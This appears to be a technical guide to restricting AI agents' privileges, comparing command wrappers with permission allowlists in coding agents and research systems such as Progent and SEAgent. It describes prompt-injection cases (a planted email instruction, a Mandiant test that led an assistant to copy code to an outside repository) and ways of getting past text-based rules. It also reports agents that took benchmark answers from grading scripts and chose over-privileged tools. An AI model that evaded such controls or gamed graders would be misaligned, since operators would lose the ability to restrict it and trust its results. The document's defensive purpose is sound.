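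One way to reach the safe state is to make commands expire. If the agent may only request "heat for ten minutes", the heater switches itself off even if the connection is lost, whereas after a "heat on" command it would stay on until somebody noticed and turned it off.

A power cycle carries the same risk on the four machines. If the `cycle` program sent separate commands to switch a server off and on, a network failure between them would leave the server off. Redfish has a reset type called PowerCycle, which makes the controller do both steps. The program should use it where the controller supports it, because the controller will finish the cycle even if the gateway goes down.

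**Safe repeats.** A connection can also fail after a command has worked but before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the command arrived, so it may well send it again. A command is safe to repeat if sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. Commands that name a final state usually qualify. For example, "switch on" does nothing to a server that is already on. Redfish also offers PushPowerButton, which imitates pressing the physical power button. A second press can undo the first, so the wrapper shouldn't offer PushPowerButton.

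Reading the status is safe to repeat, and a second service restart adds only a few seconds offline. Cycling the power twice is not safe, and the daily file also prevents that. If the agent loses the reply and sends `cycle web-2` again, the wrapper rejects the command and reports that today's power cycle has been used. The DN42 agent's template had no such protection, so each repeat created more servers. For operations that create something, the usual solution is to give each request its own number. If the service receives the same number again, it returns the earlier result instead of creating a second copy.

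### "Forbidden" and "try again"

Agents often try more powerful tools after an error, so the wrapper's error messages affect security. A vague message such as "request failed" leaves the agent to guess whether to wait, correct a typo or look for another way to do the task.

The wrapper therefore gives one of four answers, each with a next step. OK means the operation worked. FORBIDDEN means the same request will keep failing, either permanently or until the next day. TRY AGAIN appears only for temporary failures of `status` and `restart`, which are safe to repeat. FAILED covers everything else, including any power cycle that didn't report success, because the server may have lost power even if no reply came. The agent then has to read the status before anyone decides what to do.

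Exit codes 75 and 77 are Unix conventions for a temporary failure and for missing permission, so the program that runs the agent can act on them without interpreting the error text. After a 75, for example, it could wait 30 seconds and retry by itself, so the agent has no error to work around.

An agent told to try again after a forbidden request may keep sending the request until someone stops it, while an agent told "forbidden" during a brief network fault will report a broken machine when a second attempt would have worked. The three programs should therefore return 75 only when they are sure the fault is temporary, and restarts should have a generous daily cap in case the programs are wrong.

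The wrapper returns only responses from a fixed list, because raw error text from the controller could reveal internal addresses or account names and would let anyone who could influence that text send messages to the agent. An uncaught Python error would also print file paths, so a production version should catch every error and return FAILED.

These messages don't enforce anything. If an agent ignores "Do not retry," the wrapper refuses the command again and logs the attempt. Several refusals in a row are worth an alert, because they mean either that the task needs something that isn't in the table or that someone is steering the agent.

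### Where wrappers go wrong

**Bugs in privileged code.** Any program that runs with more authority than its caller is a target, including sudo. In 2021 the security company Qualys disclosed a flaw, present in sudo for almost ten years, that gave root access to any local user, even one without sudo rights. The forced command fixes the arguments that the `restarter` account passes to sudo, so the agent would have had difficulty exploiting a flaw of that type. The operator still has to install updates promptly.

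The wrapper is short enough to read in a few minutes, which is its best protection. Napier adds that writing narrow permissions has a less obvious benefit, because it forces developers to find out what their tools really do. He suggests asking whether a tool needs to run any command on any host or only to list one directory on three hosts.

Passing the agent's input straight to another program makes the wrapper shorter, but it lets the agent use every option that program has. For example, the forced command `/usr/bin/sudo /usr/bin/systemctl $SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND` names only `systemctl`, which can stop any service, shut down the machine or open a service's settings in an editor. Because the editor runs as root, it gives the agent full control of the machine. Many everyday tools have options that run other programs, so restricting the agent to one program achieves little unless the wrapper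 also restricts the arguments.

A command's destination is also an argument that a wrapper can restrict. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant's testers persuaded a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and gave it a token for a GitHub repository they controlled. GitHub was an approved site, so the assistant was able to copy sensitive internal code there. A wrapper with one fixed repository address would not have let the assistant choose the testers' repository.

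A wrapper usually becomes too permissive gradually. Someone needs to restart a second service, so the wrapper is changed to accept a service name. Next it accepts a file name so that it can show a log. Then a colleague wants to change a setting during an outage, so someone adds a `run` request that executes any script from a certain directory. Each change saves time, but together they give the agent a shell again, this time with the wrapper's privileges.

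Requests that are safe alone can also be dangerous together. "Upload a file to the scripts directory" is harmless if nothing runs the files, and "run a maintenance script" is harmless if only the operator can add scripts. Together they let the agent run any code. Whoever adds a request must therefore check it against all the existing ones, which is quick with ten pairs, but people are unlikely to do it with 200.

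A useful test is whether the operator can still list every command line the wrapper could produce. The wrapper for the four machines can produce ten. Adding a second service on each web machine raises the total to 13, as long as each new service is a new entry in the table. A free-text argument makes the list endless, so the operator should either replace the argument with a few fixed choices or stop treating the program as a narrow wrapper.

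## Permission allowlists for commands and tool calls

A wrapper suits the four machines because the operator can list every operation. But an agent that fixes bugs in the web service's code may need hundreds of different commands a week, too many for anyone to write a table entry for each. Coding agents therefore usually get a general shell, and an allowlist determines which commands run without a person's approval.

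The program that runs the agent enforces the allowlist, so the rules apply even when the model does not follow its instructions. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, describes instructions in a project file as preferences and permission rules as controls.

### One command through the rules

Claude Code has three kinds of rule. According to Anthropic, a deny rule blocks a tool call, an ask rule makes the program check with a person first, and an allow rule lets the call run without asking. For the bug-fixing agent, the operator might start with these:

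```json
{ "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Bash(rm *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(git commit *)"] } }
```

`Bash` is the shell tool, and the asterisk matches any text, including spaces. The agent has finished a fix and wants to run the tests, then send its branch to the team's shared repository:

```
npm test && git push origin fix-login
```

1. Claude Code splits the command at `&&` and compares each part with the rules.
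2. It checks the deny rules, and none matches. If one had matched either part, Claude Code would have refused the whole command.
3. It checks the ask rules. One matches the push, so a person has to decide.
4. Without that ask rule, it would have gone on to the allow rules. The tests match one but the push doesn't, and every part needs permission, so Claude Code would still have asked.

The order in which Claude Code checks rules matters more than how specific they are. If the operator has a broad ask rule that covers `git push origin fix-login` and adds an allow rule for exactly that command, Claude Code still asks, because it checks the ask rule first.

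When no rule matches, the standard mode prompts a person for approval, except for a built-in set of read-only commands such as `ls` and `grep`. Another mode skips these prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments. A deny rule that names a tool without a pattern removes that tool from the model's context. The agent then never sees the tool, which is also the advantage of the gating in Iyer and Babu's tests.

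Other coding agents resolve conflicts between rules differently. The table shows what happens to a `git push` command when an operator has an ask rule for every `git push` and an allow rule for that specific command. It is based on OpenAI's *Rules*, Docker's *Permissions* and Google's *Policy engine*.

| Agent | Which rule wins | Result for this push |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | deny, then ask, then allow | asks |
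| OpenAI's Codex | the most restrictive match | asks |
| Docker's agent | deny, then allow, then ask | runs |
| Google's Gemini CLI | the match with the highest priority number | depends on the numbers |

An operator who copies a set of rules unchanged from one product to another can therefore end up with a more permissive agent.

In non-interactive runs, where nobody is there to answer, Gemini CLI treats "ask" as a refusal, and Claude Code has a mode that does the same. The allow rules for an agent that works overnight therefore have to cover everything it needs.

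### Who may change the rules

Claude Code combines rules from user settings, project settings and the managed settings that an administrator installs. A deny rule in any of these overrides an allow rule in any other, so developers can restrict the agent further but can't remove the organisation's denials. The University of Vermont tells its users that a managed deny is absolute, although they can loosen some of the sandbox's separate rules on reading files.

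Operators can also write hooks, which are scripts that inspect each call before it runs. A hook can block a call, but Anthropic notes that returning "allow" doesn't skip the deny and ask rules. Mods, which are plugin code that runs inside Claude Code, are an exception. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block. The deny list on a personal laptop therefore works only if no installed mod overrides it.

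Gemini CLI settles conflicts between people with arithmetic:

final priority = tier + (priority ÷ 1000)

User rules are in tier 4, administrator rules are in tier 5, and priorities run from 0 to 999. The strongest user rule scores 4.999 and the weakest administrator rule scores 5.000, so administrator rules always override user rules. Unlike in Claude Code, even an administrator's allow rule overrides a user's deny rule.

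Gemini CLI loads the administrator's rules from a system directory, which on Linux and macOS must be owned by root and writable by no one else. Otherwise, the program ignores the rules in it. This keeps out an attacker's rules, but a careless change to the directory's permissions also disables the organisation's own rules. Administrators should test that a forbidden command still fails after any change to these permissions.

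For Codex, administrators can put restrictive rules in a requirements file that users can't override. OpenAI (2026) uses such requirements for its own engineers, along with allow rules for common low-risk commands. One of these allow rules lets Codex run the `get`, `describe` and `logs` subcommands of `kubectl`, a tool for managing clusters of servers, without approval. The rule doesn't restrict which objects Codex can read with `get`, and clusters often store passwords as objects. Codex can read those passwords if the account it uses has access to them.

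### Why rules on command text are weak

Claude Code compares a text rule with the command as the agent wrote it. The shell then fills in variables, expands patterns and runs nested commands, so what runs can differ from what the rule matched. Many different commands can also start the same program, and a rule written for the usual form misses the others. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule on shell commands covers the form Claude usually produces and isn't a security boundary around the program.

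Claude Code and Codex are both designed to avoid guessing how to interpret a command. Claude Code asks a person for approval when it can't fully parse a command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. Codex compares its rules with a list of arguments, so a rule for `["git", "add"]` matches only commands whose first two words are exactly `git` and `add`. It splits a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by simple operators. Otherwise, it treats the whole script as one command.

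When Codex treats a complicated script as one command, rules that allow or forbid a single program no longer match. This is safe for allow rules, but a forbidden program inside the script may not be blocked, depending on how Codex handles commands that aren't on any list.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) turns this problem into a checklist item for the harness, the program around the model. The harness should approve a shell command without asking only if it has read the command exactly. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, fails 14 of the 30 items on the checklist, including this one. It passes 11, and 5 are untested. These results are one developer's assessment of his own product, but developers have little reason to exaggerate their own failures.

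The other weakness remains even when the program parses the command correctly. `npm test` runs whatever test script the project defines, and the agent's job includes editing the project. An agent that is allowed to run the tests and edit files can therefore run any code under its account. Allowing interpreters or most build tools has the same effect. A stricter pattern doesn't help, because the operator meant to allow that exact command. Removing the rule would stop the agent from running tests, which would leave it little use for fixing bugs.

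Rules that forbid commands (denylists) also require whoever writes them to think of every alternative in advance. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 real denylists failed to fully block the operations they were meant to block.

Text rules are still useful for catching accidents and reducing the number of approval prompts. But the bug-fixing agent's account and sandbox set the limit on what it can damage. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for Codex, where the sandbox determines what the agent can do and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval.

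### Rules on structured tool calls

A structured tool call avoids the shell. The agent supplies a tool name and separate arguments, as in `power_cycle(machine="web-2")`, and the tool receives the same values that the permission rule checked. Anthropic therefore recommends restricting web access through Claude Code's fetch tool, where a rule can name the permitted domain, instead of writing patterns for download commands. The restriction works only if the agent can't also reach the network through the shell.

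Structured tool calls help only to the extent that their arguments are simple. If a tool called `run_query` accepts any database query as text, the database interprets that text after the permission check, so the operator must again write rules for text.

Current coding agents offer limited checks on these arguments. In Claude Code's settings files, rules for tools from Model Context Protocol servers can name a tool but not its arguments, so an allow rule for `power_cycle` would cover db-1 as well as the three web machines. To exclude db-1, the operator would have to write a hook, offer a separate tool for each machine or leave the check to the server. Gemini CLI checks arguments by converting them to a single string and searching it for a pattern. A loose pattern such as `web-2` would also match a call that targets db-1 and mentions web-2 in a comment field.

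*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a module that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against rules on the arguments. If no rule matches, the module blocks the call.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. By the time the agent has read enough to do this, the policy looks like this in simplified notation:

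```
allow search_emails(sender = "alice@gmail.com", subject = "TODOs for the week")
allow read_emails(recent = 20)
allow get_slack_info()
allow send_slack_msg(to = "alice", body = *)
```

The policy couldn't have looked like this at the start, because nobody knew what the email said. A language model writes the first version from the user's task, which allows only the search, and proposes an update after each tool result. A model that reads emails can follow instructions in them, so Progent doesn't trust it to loosen the policy. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. Progent applies the update automatically only if

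L(P′) ⊆ L(P)

where L(P) is the set of calls that P allows. Any update that adds a call needs approval, and that has to include one that swaps an old permission for a new one, or the agent could gain authority without anyone agreeing.

In the example, adding the three tools for reading messages and posting to Slack needs approval, but restricting the Slack recipient to the user's own name, "alice", does not. One of the 20 messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the instruction fools the model, the model proposes a rule for sending email, the solver identifies the rule as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. If the agent tries to send the email anyway, Progent blocks it because no rule matches.

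Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks of attacks on agents that use tools. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. They report that the agents remained as useful as before. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

These are large reductions, but the remaining percentages need careful reading because the check is deterministic. Repeating a blocked call won't work while the policy stays the same, but an attacker who finds a harmful call that the policy permits can use it every time. For example, the Slack rule above accepts any text in the body, so an attacker could still change what the summary says.

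*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises an earlier version of Progent because it doesn't cover attacks on the agent's written answers, its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and a malicious tool result could cause the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver and the approval step largely address the last objection, provided someone responds to the approval requests properly. An operator who sets Progent to approve every expansion automatically loses this protection. The other two objections still apply.

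*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines a permission as a place in a tree plus an action. This avoids the tedium of listing allowed arguments when resources have a natural hierarchy, such as days within months or machines within groups. For example, an agent with the `create` action on `Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)` can add events on that day but cannot change existing ones. A question mark stands for every value at that level.

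The ten pairs of operation and machine fit into four permissions:

```
Group(web)::Machine(?)       read
Group(web)::Machine(?)       restart
Group(web)::Machine(?)       cycle
Group(db)::Machine(db-1)     read
```

This is shorter than ten rules, but if the operator adds a fourth web machine to the group, the agent gets three more pairs without anyone editing the policy. Naming each machine avoids this. A permission also contains only a resource and an action, so the limit of one power cycle a day would have to stay in the wrapper.

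To check a call, AC4A starts with everything the call needs and subtracts each permission the agent has:

R₀ = {Need}
Rᵢ = everything left of Rᵢ₋₁ after subtracting permission i

AC4A subtracts the agent's permissions from the resources a call needs and allows the call only if nothing is left. It repeats this check for each action the call involves. Suppose a tool restarts all three web services at once, but the agent may restart only those on web-1 and web-2. Subtracting those two leaves web-3, so AC4A refuses the whole call.

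The security of the check depends on the subtraction function, which each application supplies. Sharma and Grossman write that the check remains sound as long as the function never returns resources outside the original need. That condition is too weak, because a function that always returned nothing would satisfy it and approve every call. The function must also never drop a resource that the permission doesn't cover, and developers who use AC4A should test for that.

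The framework works both for agents that use a browser and for agents that call tools directly. Users grant permissions through a dashboard that the agent can't operate on its own. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the framework in two case studies: a game of noughts and crosses, and a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. The case studies test whether the permissions work on real services, not how well they withstand attacks, so there are no success rates to compare with Progent's.

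**Checking sequences of calls.** Calls that are each safe can be dangerous in combination, as with a wrapper's requests. A support agent's job includes reading customer records and answering customers, but an agent that does both can send one customer's records to another.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework. Under mandatory access control, a central policy applies to every program, and no program can relax it. SEAgent labels each agent, tool and database with security attributes and records in a graph how information moves between them. The policy specifies which paths to allow, block or refer to the user.

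Their smart home example shows why the path matters. Guests can leave messages, and the owner can ask the agent to read them or to open the front door. If a guest's message contains an instruction to open the door, the agent may follow it when the owner asks for the messages. A list of permitted calls doesn't prevent this, because the owner is allowed both to read messages and to open the door. A path rule can block door commands that follow from a guest's message and still allow the owner to open the door directly.

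Ji and colleagues report that no attacks on SEAgent succeeded in AgentDojo or in InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. On separate tests of ordinary work, SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates tools from one another, completed up to 34% fewer tasks and wrongly flagged up to 20% of legitimate activity in tasks that needed several tools. The SEAgent and Progent teams each ran their own tests with their own policies, so the results don't prove that SEAgent is safer than Progent.

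In SEAgent, Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them. That assumption looks doubtful, because ToolPrivBench found six models that often chose over-privileged tools when no attacker was involved. A path rule that checks for untrusted text won't necessarily catch an agent that picks the administrator's tool after an ordinary error.

On the four machines, a simple path rule might forbid a power cycle after the agent has read text that outsiders can influence. The agent always reads a machine's status before cycling its power, so labelling status reports as untrusted would block every power cycle. The wrapper's status command returns only fixed fields, so it is reasonable to label its output as trusted. A tool that displays web server logs should be labelled as untrusted, because anyone who visits the site can put text in the logs.

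### How allowlists grow

A narrow allowlist can become broad within six months, and much of the growth comes from approval prompts. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, one of the answers is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". Choosing this saves a rule that allows the test command with any arguments, in every future session anywhere in that repository. If the person approves a compound command this way, Claude Code may save up to five rules at once.

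Products differ in how far a saved answer reaches:

- Claude Code stores the rule for one repository. Approvals for editing files end with the session.
- Codex writes it to the user's own rules file, outside any one project. It may also suggest a broader rule, which OpenAI advises users to review carefully before accepting.
- Gemini CLI ties it to the current mode and all more permissive ones. An approval in the strictest mode, which is meant for read-only planning, therefore applies in every mode.

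These rules break the principle that a permission should end with the task. A developer who approved a command during an outage in March has probably forgotten it by June, but the agent can still run it.

An allowlist can also grow through project files, because a repository can contain permission rules that the operator may not have written. Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after the user has seen them in a dialog and accepted the folder as trusted. It applies deny and ask rules immediately, since they can only restrict the agent. If the file of saved answers is under version control, someone else may have supplied it, so Claude Code also waits until the user trusts the folder before applying its rules. Codex likewise loads a project's rules only once the user trusts the project, while Gemini CLI currently ignores project-level rules.

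Claude Code shows no trust dialog in unattended runs, so they need more care. Anthropic recommends deciding beforehand what an unfamiliar repository may run, and provides an option to ignore the project's settings files.

The agent could also edit the rules. Three requirements in Joshi's checklist apply here: the harness decides refusals first, it accepts no grants from a project before the user trusts that project, and it keeps standing grants where the model can't change them. Crewroom meets the last two but not the first. The last requirement is hard to guarantee with text rules alone on a developer's laptop, because a test script runs as the same user who owns the settings file. The allowlist needs the same protection as the wrapper's files, which root owns.

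Managed settings provide that protection in Claude Code. An administrator can also make them the only source of permission rules, so that saved answers and project files can no longer widen the agent's access. This is the right choice for an agent with a stable job, such as looking after the four machines. It would frustrate developers who use the bug-fixing agent, which keeps needing new commands. For that agent, the team can keep the shared rules in version control, where a colleague reviews every addition, and delete the saved answers once a month. The prompts that reappear will show which rules people still need.

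### A ten-line policy for a coding agent

In an interview with Help Net Security, Vinay Thakker of KloudStax suggests ten lines for a coding agent with terminal access. He recommends an allowlist because such an agent "will always find the command you didn't think to forbid", and wants the harness to enforce every line. He says several lines shouldn't depend on the command policy, so that they hold even if the agent gets around it. He assigns branch protection to version control, network rules to the firewall and credential access to the identity system. The other entries in the right-hand column extend his reasoning.

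| | What the line requires | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent works in one repository, in a disposable environment, and can't read or write outside it | sandbox |
| 2 | It runs only approved build, test, lint and format tools, read-only git commands and edits within the repository; anything else asks | command policy |
| 3 | Its environment contains no credentials, and a broker handles requests that need one | identity system |
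| 4 | It can't open files that contain secrets, even if one turns up in the workspace | sandbox, and keeping such files out |
| 5 | It can reach only the internal package mirror and the hosts the project needs | firewall |
| 6 | Packages come only from the internal repository, and a person approves new dependencies | firewall and code review |
| 7 | It can commit to its own branch and propose changes, but can't merge, force-push or push to protected branches | version control |
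| 8 | Anything that changes shared infrastructure or data stops and asks | command policy and identity system |
| 9 | It can't gain privileges or change its own policy, hooks or configuration | account and file ownership |
| 10 | The log records every command with the agent's identity and task, and a cap on spending or running time ends the session | harness |

Line 7 shows the benefit of moving a rule. In the earlier example, the operator's ask rule for `git push` depended on Claude Code recognising the command. If the repository server instead refuses pushes to protected branches from the agent's account, the push is blocked however the agent writes the command and whichever script runs it.

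Line 4 is similar. Claude Code can block its own file tools and the file commands it recognises from opening a secret file, but the rule doesn't cover a program that opens the file directly. A sandbox can block both kinds of access, and no rule is needed if the file is kept out of the workspace.

Line 6 addresses a common gap in network allowlists. Agents need to install packages, so operators allow the public package registries, and according to Thakker this is where most of these lists fail unnoticed. An internal repository gives the team one place to hold back unreviewed packages.

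For line 8, Thakker would separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. The agent can prepare an infrastructure change and run the plan, but applying it requires the same review as a human engineer's change. If the agent's account can't apply changes, this restriction holds even when the command policy fails to recognise a deployment.

Only line 2 must still rely mainly on command text, and it permits build and test tools that can run any code. Lines 1, 3 and 5 make that acceptable because they confine whatever the tests run to a disposable environment with no credentials and almost no network access. An operator who adopts line 2 alone would get little of the policy's protection, even though that line is its most visible part. The list is one practitioner's advice, and Thakker offers no test results for it, but most of it relies on controls that companies already use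 for automated build systems.

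## Choosing between a wrapper and an allowlist

Instead of writing a wrapper, an operator could add one allowlist rule for any command that begins with `ipmitool`, the usual command-line tool for IPMI controllers. That rule would cover every hardware status read and power cycle the agent needs on the four machines. It takes a minute to add, while the wrapper takes an afternoon or so to write and test, but it accepts far more than the wrapper's ten requests.

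### What one rule accepts

The tool's current manual, Arch Linux's *ipmitool(1)*, lists 36 top-level commands, which makes 144 pairs of command and machine across the four machines. Some of these commands would do nothing here, because they only process files or are meant for one manufacturer's hardware. Most of the others have subcommands. The `power` command has seven (status, on, off, cycle, reset, diag and soft), which makes 28 possible operations on the four machines. The task needs seven of these operations, which are `status` on all four machines and `cycle` on the three web machines. The three service restarts go through the operating system, so they would need separate rules.

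Outside the `power` command, the rule also accepts changes to accounts, network settings and firmware:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `power off` | cuts the power without shutting down the operating system first |
| `user set password 2` | removes the password from account 2, because the command gives no new one |
| `user priv 3 4` | makes account 3 an administrator |
| `lan set 1 access off` | turns off the controller's network access |
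| `sel clear` | permanently deletes the log of hardware events |
| `chassis bootdev pxe` | makes the machine start up from the network next time |
| `hpm upgrade` and a file name | replaces the firmware |

A rule that allows every `ipmitool` command sets no practical limit on the agent. `exec` runs a list of commands from a file, `shell` opens an interactive session, and `raw` sends the controller any bytes the caller types. For example, `raw 0x00 0x02 0x00` switches a machine off, and a deny rule for `power off` wouldn't catch it. The allow rule doesn't fix the address either, so it covers every controller on the network that accepts the password. `sdr dump` and `sel save` sound like reads, but they can do damage because they write to any file the caller names on the computer where `ipmitool` runs.

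The set of commands that a wildcard rule allows can also grow without anyone editing the rule. An older `ipmitool` manual from Debian lists nine `chassis` subcommands. The current manual adds `bootmbox`, which can write data that the machine reads as it starts up. A rule allowing `ipmitool chassis *` would have started accepting `bootmbox` as soon as someone upgraded to a version that included it.

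The controllers would refuse some of these commands if the agent used the restricted accounts described earlier. However, `ipmitool` requests administrator level by default, and its manual says that power functions require it, although the IPMI standard requires only Operator. Someone who sees the agent's login fail and follows the manual would give the agent an administrator account, which can run every command in the table.

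### Narrowing the rule

The obvious improvement is to allow only `power` commands, but the syntax makes this awkward. As the examples in OpenBMC's *IPMITOOL cheatsheet* show, the address, username and password come before the command, so a short rule needs a wildcard in the middle: `ipmitool * power *`. That rule also accepts this command:

```
ipmitool -H db-1 user set password 2 power 20
```

It changes the password of account 2 to "power". (The 20 sets the maximum length.)

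To avoid this, the operator has to write out all the options, with one rule for each machine:

```
ipmitool -I lanplus -H web-1 -U agent -L OPERATOR -f /etc/agent/pw power *
```

From there, each step removes more of the operations the task doesn't need:

| Rules | Accepted on the four machines | Not needed for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that begins with `ipmitool` | no practical limit | no practical limit |
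| Fixed options, any `power` command | 28 | 21 |
| Fixed options, only `power status` and `power cycle` | 8 | 1 |
| The same, without `power cycle` on db-1 | 7 | 0 |

The last row consists of seven complete commands with no wildcards. Together with three exact commands for the service restarts, they allow ten operations, the same number as the wrapper. The allowlist is now effectively a wrapper, because the operator has written out every operation and has to edit the list to add an eleventh.

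It is also a rather poor wrapper. If the agent puts the options in a different order, the command no longer matches, even though the effect is the same. The rules can't count power cycles, so nothing enforces the daily limit on them. The worst problem is that an agent that runs `ipmitool` under its own account can usually read the password, because the tool takes it from the command line, a file, an environment variable or a prompt. A broker for web requests can't help, because IPMI doesn't use HTTP.

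Fixing the password and the missing limit would take a separate program under a different account, which is to say a command wrapper.

### Testing whether the controls match the policy

Counting commands works for `ipmitool`, but an operator also needs a way to judge controls that nobody can count. Zhou and Zhang give a general test, which is that every effect the controls allow must be one that the approved policy permits:

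α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

- P is the approved policy, which here means the ten pairs and their limits.
- M(P) is what the operator sets up to implement the policy, including credentials and enforcement rules.
- E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow.
- α translates each effect into the policy's terms. For example, it turns `raw 0x00 0x02 0x00` on web-1 into "switch off web-1".
- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits.

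If a policy limits a total, both sides of the formula contain histories instead of single actions. For example, a policy can allow a power cycle of web-2 at 03:10 or at 15:40, but not both on the same day.

Checking the wrapper takes ten lookups. Each request translates into one permitted pair, and the dated files rule out a second power cycle on the same day. The result holds only if the three programs behind the wrapper do just what their names suggest. Surapani and colleagues identify hidden side effects as the main thing that checks in a tool wrapper miss. For example, if someone moves the company's mail server onto web-2, a power cycle there will also interrupt the mail, even though the wrapper hasn't changed. Zhou and Zhang suggest keeping a written description of each tool's possible effects and rechecking it against the policy whenever the tool's behaviour changes.

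M(P) also includes everything else the agent can use. If the operator's SSH key is on the agent's computer, the setup fails the test even if the wrapper is perfect.

The allowlist rule that accepts any command beginning with `ipmitool` is too broad, because it allows `power off`, which the policy doesn't. The allowlist of ten exact commands enforces the policy for each action on its own but not for a sequence of actions, because it allows a second power cycle on the same day.

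According to Zhou and Zhang, a program can check the condition if three requirements are met. The policy and the descriptions of effects must use simple enough logic, such as finite lists. The translation may overstate what a command can do but must never understate it. Nothing may bypass the controls.

The requirement never to understate effects is hard to meet for the bug-fixing agent, because `npm test` can run any code. The only safe translation is "anything this account can do from this sandbox", so the allowlist can permit the command only if the policy permits all of that. This policy is reasonable if the sandbox contains only a copy of the repository, but dangerous if it also contains the production database's password.

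The formula doesn't measure usefulness, since controls that refuse everything would pass. Operators also need to count the permitted actions that the controls refuse. Zhou and Zhang recommend that benchmarks count these false refusals as well as the permissions that agents have but don't use. Unused permissions don't appear in the logs of normal work, so a rule that allows `power off` may be unsafe even if the agent hasn't typed it in a month.

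### The two designs side by side

| | Wrapper | Allowlist over a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the accepted set | ten requests | no practical limit once a rule covers a general tool or an interpreter |
| Result of one wrong rule | usually one extra pair, such as a power cycle on db-1, but far more if an argument goes unchecked | possibly account changes on every controller |
| Work of adding an operation | a table entry, sometimes a new program, and a check against the existing requests | one line, or one click on an approval prompt |
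| Useful actions refused | everything the operator didn't foresee | few while someone is there to approve unfamiliar commands, more overnight |
| Clarity of the log | one line with the operation, the machine and the result | the exact command, but not what the scripts it started did |
| Fit with open-ended work | poor | good |

In a similar comparison, *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, rates several ways for automated systems to update the configuration of web servers. It rates full shell access over SSH poor for auditing and for expressing least privilege, and a forced command good for both. However, it considers the forced command difficult to scale to many different actions. The ratings are the judgements of experienced engineers rather than measurements. The shell they rated also has no allowlist, and adding one would improve its score for least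 privilege at least a little.

### When a wrapper is the better choice

The wrapper's advantage is greatest when a mistake does serious damage and the list of operations is short. Cutting the power to a database in the middle of a write can set work back by days, so preventing it once would justify the afternoon spent on the wrapper. The operator can also test the wrapper almost completely by sending all ten permitted requests and a selection of forbidden ones, whereas `ipmitool *` accepts more commands than anyone could test.

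The wrapper also makes incidents easier to investigate. Barrett and colleagues point out that a log entry for an interactive session shows little about what the person did, and that people can easily get around session recording tools. With the wrapper, a log entry such as "cycle web-2, 03:10, OK" describes the whole action.

These advantages take more work to maintain the more often the list changes. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to add and review one operation. If the four machines need two new operations a year, that is half an hour of work a year. If a programming agent needs 200 new commands a week, that is 50 hours a week, more than a full-time job. Barrett and colleagues also warn that an operator who builds a text-based protocol on top of forced commands is starting to reinvent remote procedure calls, and they recommend using an existing framework such as gRPC instead. The two-word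 requests on the four machines are well short of that point.

### When an allowlist is the better choice

The best evidence for giving agents a shell comes from *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the same office tasks through different interfaces, which included a shell alone and a fixed catalogue of tools that accepted only structured calls.

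On TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of 174 tasks at a simulated software company, the shell scored 24.6 percentage points higher than the catalogue (95% interval 20.6 to 29.0). On APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, the gap was 6.2 points (3.6 to 8.7). The shell was also cheaper. With Opus 4.8, the average task on TheAgentCompany cost $0.37 with the shell and $1.20 with the catalogue.

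The catalogue for TheAgentCompany had 60 tools written specifically to cover its tasks, but agents using it still fell far behind. A wrapper also gives an agent a fixed catalogue, so for work like this it would probably block much of what makes the agent useful.

The study's third interface was programmatic tool calling, in which the agent writes a short program that can loop over the catalogue's tools and combine them, but can't do anything else. Agents scored 3.5 points higher with it than with ordinary tool calls on TheAgentCompany and about the same on APEX-Agents, so the ability to combine calls explains only part of the gap. Access to things outside the catalogue may explain more, though the models may also have had more training with shells.

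A shell also makes it easier to add platforms. According to *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), for each new platform, an agent with a single shell tool needs only new configuration and documentation, whereas narrow tools need new code.

However, the agents in these results used a shell without an allowlist, and allowlist rules would have interfered with how they used it. On TheAgentCompany, 94.3% of shell calls combined commands or used features such as pipes and multi-line scripts. On APEX-Agents, 67.8% contained loops or similar control structures, often inside longer embedded programs. An allowlist that refuses such programs would block much of the work. If it permits `python3 *`, the agent can run any program, and only the isolation around the agent limits the damage.

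The study also shows why isolation matters. During development, some agents with a shell took answers from the grading scripts in the benchmark's public repository, and some read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them. Mak and colleagues had to block access to the repository and encrypt the files before running the final tests.

No published study appears to compare a wrapper with an allowlist directly. Mak and colleagues measured scores and costs, but not harm. Yang and colleagues measured which tools agents choose, but not how different restrictions change the outcome. Tests of systems such as Progent compare agents with and without a policy.

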